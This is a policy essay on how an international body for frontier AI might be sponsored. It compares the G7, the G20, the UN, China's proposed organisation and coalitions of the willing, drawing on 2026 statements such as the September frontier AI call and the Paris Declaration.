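Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has signalled that AI will feature in Britain's G20 presidency. His essay in the Miami summit's official-looking companion volume is titled "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda". Global Governance Media published the volume with the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group. Xi's essay in the same volume calls for "just, equitable" governance of AI.

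Britain is unusually well placed to take up Carney's idea. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and has the AI Security Institute. Bailey, who wants governments to start by testing models, is chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England. A British presidency could therefore bring together the finance track, which has the experienced supervisors, and the AI officials, who understand the models. It could hold a joint meeting of finance and AI ministers and commission a report from both groups.

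Britain would still need American consent for anything the whole G20 adopts, and it will be reluctant to quarrel with Washington over AI while the United States chairs the G7. But South Korea, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2028, hosted the second AI safety summit and has its own AI law, so it would probably be receptive to a report that Britain commissioned in 2027.

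## The United Nations, coalitions of states and China as sponsors

If the United States keeps a new AI body out of both the G7 and the G20, Mark Carney will have to find other sponsors, and he has already begun looking. In September 2026 he and the leaders of 19 other countries asked the members of the United Nations to consider a new institution for AI. In November Canada signed a declaration in Paris with eight other governments and nine companies, and Carney discussed AI governance with China's president, Xi Jinping.

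### The statement of September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement on frontier AI on 21 September 2026, just before world leaders met at the UN in New York. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre recruited Carney by text message and that Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." It also quotes a two-page paper by Støre and Stubb, which is probably the joint statement, since the quoted words appear there.

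Press reports differ on how many countries signed the call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories. They are Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and 21 people from 20 countries, since both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission for the version that the Dutch government posted a day later. Another country may have joined by then, or the count may include Finland twice.

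The signatories include Canada and Germany, the only G7 countries to sign, along with Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American country signed, nor did the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

The leaders want "mandatory pre-deployment testing" of frontier models, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They address this demand to companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass one.

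They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted testing, which would matter much more to Kenya than to Germany.

Finally, they ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. It would do more than Carney's technology stability board, because it would combine the work of the Basel Committee, the FATF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

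The thresholds would be hard to use. If governments agreed to meet as soon as any model could break into a power grid without human help, somebody would have to test every leading model for that ability, including unreleased models that companies use internally. Otherwise, governments might learn of the ability only after a model had broken into a grid.

The statement names nobody to do the exploring and, unlike the G7's instructions to the FATF in 1989, sets no deadline.

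### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments. Neither covers military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition can stop a G20 decision but not a General Assembly one, though the Assembly cannot force the United States to comply with its decisions.

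In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a UN timeline. It presented its first assessment in Geneva in July, about five months after its members were appointed, which is much faster than the UN's climate panel works.

#### The Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first time all UN members had gathered for a meeting dedicated to AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It ended with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

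Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the work on safety at the UN's AI dialogue. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they report that 170 countries took part and found some common ground. But they also complain that the scientists and the diplomats have no structured way to talk to each other, and they want a formal channel set up before the next round in May.

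They also ask the UN to write a common safety baseline from existing documents, such as the G7's Hiroshima code, and to set up a trust fund so that poorer countries can afford to attend. They want a few countries to try shared testing grounds for regulation, where companies could test new products in several countries at once, as financial regulators already allow through the Global Financial Innovation Network. None of this would create a supervisor, but a common baseline would save a later body some of the work.

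#### The Security Council

On 23 September the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

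The UN Security Council is the only one of these forums that can bind every country without a treaty. In 2004 it required all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could similarly require every country to make violating Amodei's ban a crime. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, but neither has an obvious reason to block one that keeps pathogens away from terrorists. The Council would be much less suited to supervising companies, because every dispute about a model could become a dispute between the Council's permanent members.

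#### Legitimacy and speed

The UN's universal membership gives a seat to countries that use AI but don't build it. Most of them have no seat of their own in the G20 and could reasonably object to carrying out standards that others wrote. The Financial Stability Forum had this problem with the countries it was trying to reform. Universal membership also leaves fewer places where a developer could escape the rules, at least in principle.

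Including so many countries takes time. If each of the 170 countries in Geneva had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than 14 hours of a two-day meeting. A UN advisory body called for global governance of AI in 2023, but governments did not hold their first dedicated meeting until July 2026. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both superpowers wanted, was founded in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

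A body with 193 members also cannot keep a secret. If a testing institute found that a new model could break into hospital software, it would not want to tell every government in the world before the software's maker had fixed the flaw.

The UN could reduce these problems by giving the mandate and leaving the work to a smaller group. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-member board, which includes the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. An AI body could copy this structure, but governments would still have to agree on its founding text and who gets the seats.

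### China's proposal and the talks with Carney

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November.

The proposal emphasises development and access more than supervision. China presents AI as something that all countries should share, and it wants to help poorer ones build their skills. This appeals to governments that cannot afford American models, or that lost access to two of them in June 2026. China can also offer these governments models, because Chinese companies publish many of the best downloadable ones.

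China told G20 ministers in September 2026 that it preferred the UN as the main channel for AI standards, so it is unclear how much importance it now gives its own organisation. It may well want both, with the UN writing the rules and the Shanghai organisation running projects.

If China sponsored supervision, it could bring in its own developers, which no Western forum can do, and its officials already have legal powers over those developers. But American allies would be reluctant to send confidential test results to a secretariat in Shanghai. The Basel Committee and the FSB have their secretariats in Switzerland, and an AI body that wanted both Chinese and American members would probably need a similar location.

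Carney's meeting with Xi around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November 2026 produced only a general promise of closer cooperation on AI governance. Canada did not join the Chinese organisation, and China did not endorse Carney's board.

The two governments could still take a modest step, such as having Canadian and Chinese testers run the same safety tests on the same downloadable model and compare the results. This would reveal few secrets on either side. After enough such exercises, Chinese officials might be easier to bring into a larger body.

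Even this carries a risk for Canada. When it reached a limited trade deal with China in January 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods. A Canadian agreement with China on frontier AI could provoke him again, and Canada sells far more to the United States than to China.

### The case for starting with the willing

A coalition can start without waiting for the slowest or most hostile government. Støre and Stubb gathered their signatures quickly because a leader who disliked the text could decline to sign but could not veto it. In the same month the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, wanted a group of European countries to move faster on international rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026).

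The history of finance supports starting with a small group of countries. The Basel Committee and the FATF both began that way, and other countries adopted their standards because they could lose trading partners or foreign money by staying outside.

But these small groups contained most of the industry they wanted to supervise. An AI coalition without the United States and China would have almost none of the leading developers. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a brief from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, points out that the two countries also dominate computing power and applications. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) raised the same doubt about the September statement the day after its launch.

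Exclusion would also hurt a country less in AI than in finance. A coalition's most useful benefit to members would be early warning of dangerous models. If it withheld a warning from Brazil as punishment for staying outside, criminals could attack Brazilian hospitals and then use the hospitals' computers to attack members. The coalition would therefore want to share warnings with non-members, at least in an emergency. It could reserve detailed test results and joint research for members, but few governments would change their laws to get those.

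#### Companies without their governments

A coalition might get the developers to join even if their governments refuse. On 9 November 2026, France, Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. So did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

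The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promise to be able to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This promise is a meaningful addition to the September statement because some of the worst dangers could appear before a company releases a model.

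Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives outside testers only two weeks, and no access to a version of the model without safeguards, could argue that it already complies. The signatories also commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but the details are vague. They see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. CeSIA was right, since the text provides for no inspector, deadline or penalty.

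The American government could also obstruct the coalition, as it reportedly has with Britain's AI Security Institute. If it told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the coalition's testers, the companies would almost certainly comply, even if that meant breaking a voluntary promise made in Paris.

Still, 24 countries have endorsed at least one of the two documents, including five of the seven G7 members. Twenty signed the September text, and another four signed only in Paris. Five countries signed both: Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

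#### Market size

Coalition members could use access to their customers as leverage. Suppose the coalition's rules cost a developer $100 million a year in testing, staff and delayed sales. If only Norway adopts the rules, and the developer makes $30 million a year there, leaving is cheaper than complying. If the European Union, Britain, Japan and Canada all adopt them, and the developer makes $2 billion a year there, it will probably comply.

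This works only if the members pass the same rules and stick together when a company threatens to withdraw. If it did withdraw, their own hospitals and businesses would ask for the model back. The EU has the largest market and the strongest legal powers in the group, so the coalition would depend heavily on whether the European Commission was willing to use those powers. Washington could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies.

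#### Joint testing

The coalition would need to know what the models can do, and it is better placed to find that out. Britain has an experienced testing institute and some legal authority over Google DeepMind in London. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI security and international governance, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They will also explore joint testing, according to Teige's *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact* (2026).

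Norway is not a member of the international network of testing institutes, so this is a way for a country with little experience of its own to draw on Britain's. If ten countries did the same, each could specialise, with one testing for hacking abilities and another for weaknesses in Arabic or Swahili. They could examine any released or downloadable model, including Chinese ones, without asking Washington or Beijing. They would find dangers earlier than they do now, but for models that companies keep on their own computers, this would usually still be after release.

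#### Chip supply

The most aggressive option is to use the supply of chips. Every maker of the most advanced AI chips needs machines from ASML, a company in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government signed both documents. Japan, which signed in Paris, makes many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories use. In July 2026 the Dutch government published an international AI strategy, and Holland High Tech's *Government launches international AI strategy* (2026) lists the country's strong chip industry among the government's reasons for seeking a leading role alongside like-minded countries.

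This threat is not very credible, though. ASML relies on American parts, including light sources from a factory in San Diego, so the United States could cut off its supply in return. The machines already in the factories would keep running for years, and most European members depend on the United States for their defence. Chips are more useful to the coalition as a reason for Washington to consult it than as a means of coercion. Members could also help track where large numbers of chips end up, which any future inspection of AI would require.

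#### The landmine treaty

Canada and Norway have led a coalition like this before. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later and sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The existing disarmament talks had made little progress because they worked by consensus. Norway hosted the final negotiations, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia never joined, yet the legal trade in these mines almost stopped.

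The mine-ban treaty is an encouraging example of speed, but it is a poor model for AI in one respect. Each country that signed could destroy its own mines, whereas most members of an AI coalition have no frontier models to control, so their success depends on companies based in other countries.

The landmine treaty has also weakened as the threat from a non-member has grown. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which signed the September statement on AI, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia. A coalition that asked its members to hold back useful AI while rivals went ahead could lose members for the same reason. A coalition that mostly tested models and shared warnings would require them to give up much less.

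### The four forums compared

A coalition could start first and report to one of the larger forums later. Britain would be a natural link because it signed the Paris declaration and chairs the G20 in 2027. Stanciuc reported that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during that presidency.

| Forum | Frontier developers covered | Legitimacy | Speed | Present obstacle |
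|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | American, Canadian, European and Japanese; no Chinese | Low outside rich democracies | Fast; five months for the Hiroshima code | The United States chairs in 2027 and would probably want to lead any body itself |
| G20 | Nearly all, including Chinese | Fairly high; most of the world economy | Fast in a crisis, otherwise slow | The United States opposes new bodies, and decisions need consensus |
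| United Nations | All in principle | Highest; 193 members | Slow; about two and a half years from an advisory body's appeal to a first meeting | American opposition, and vetoes in the Security Council |
| Coalition of the willing | A few, such as Mistral and Cohere, under members' laws; OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft by voluntary promise | Moderate; several continents, but no Latin American members so far | Potentially the fastest, since no outsider has a veto | No secretariat, deadline or legal power over most American and Chinese developers |
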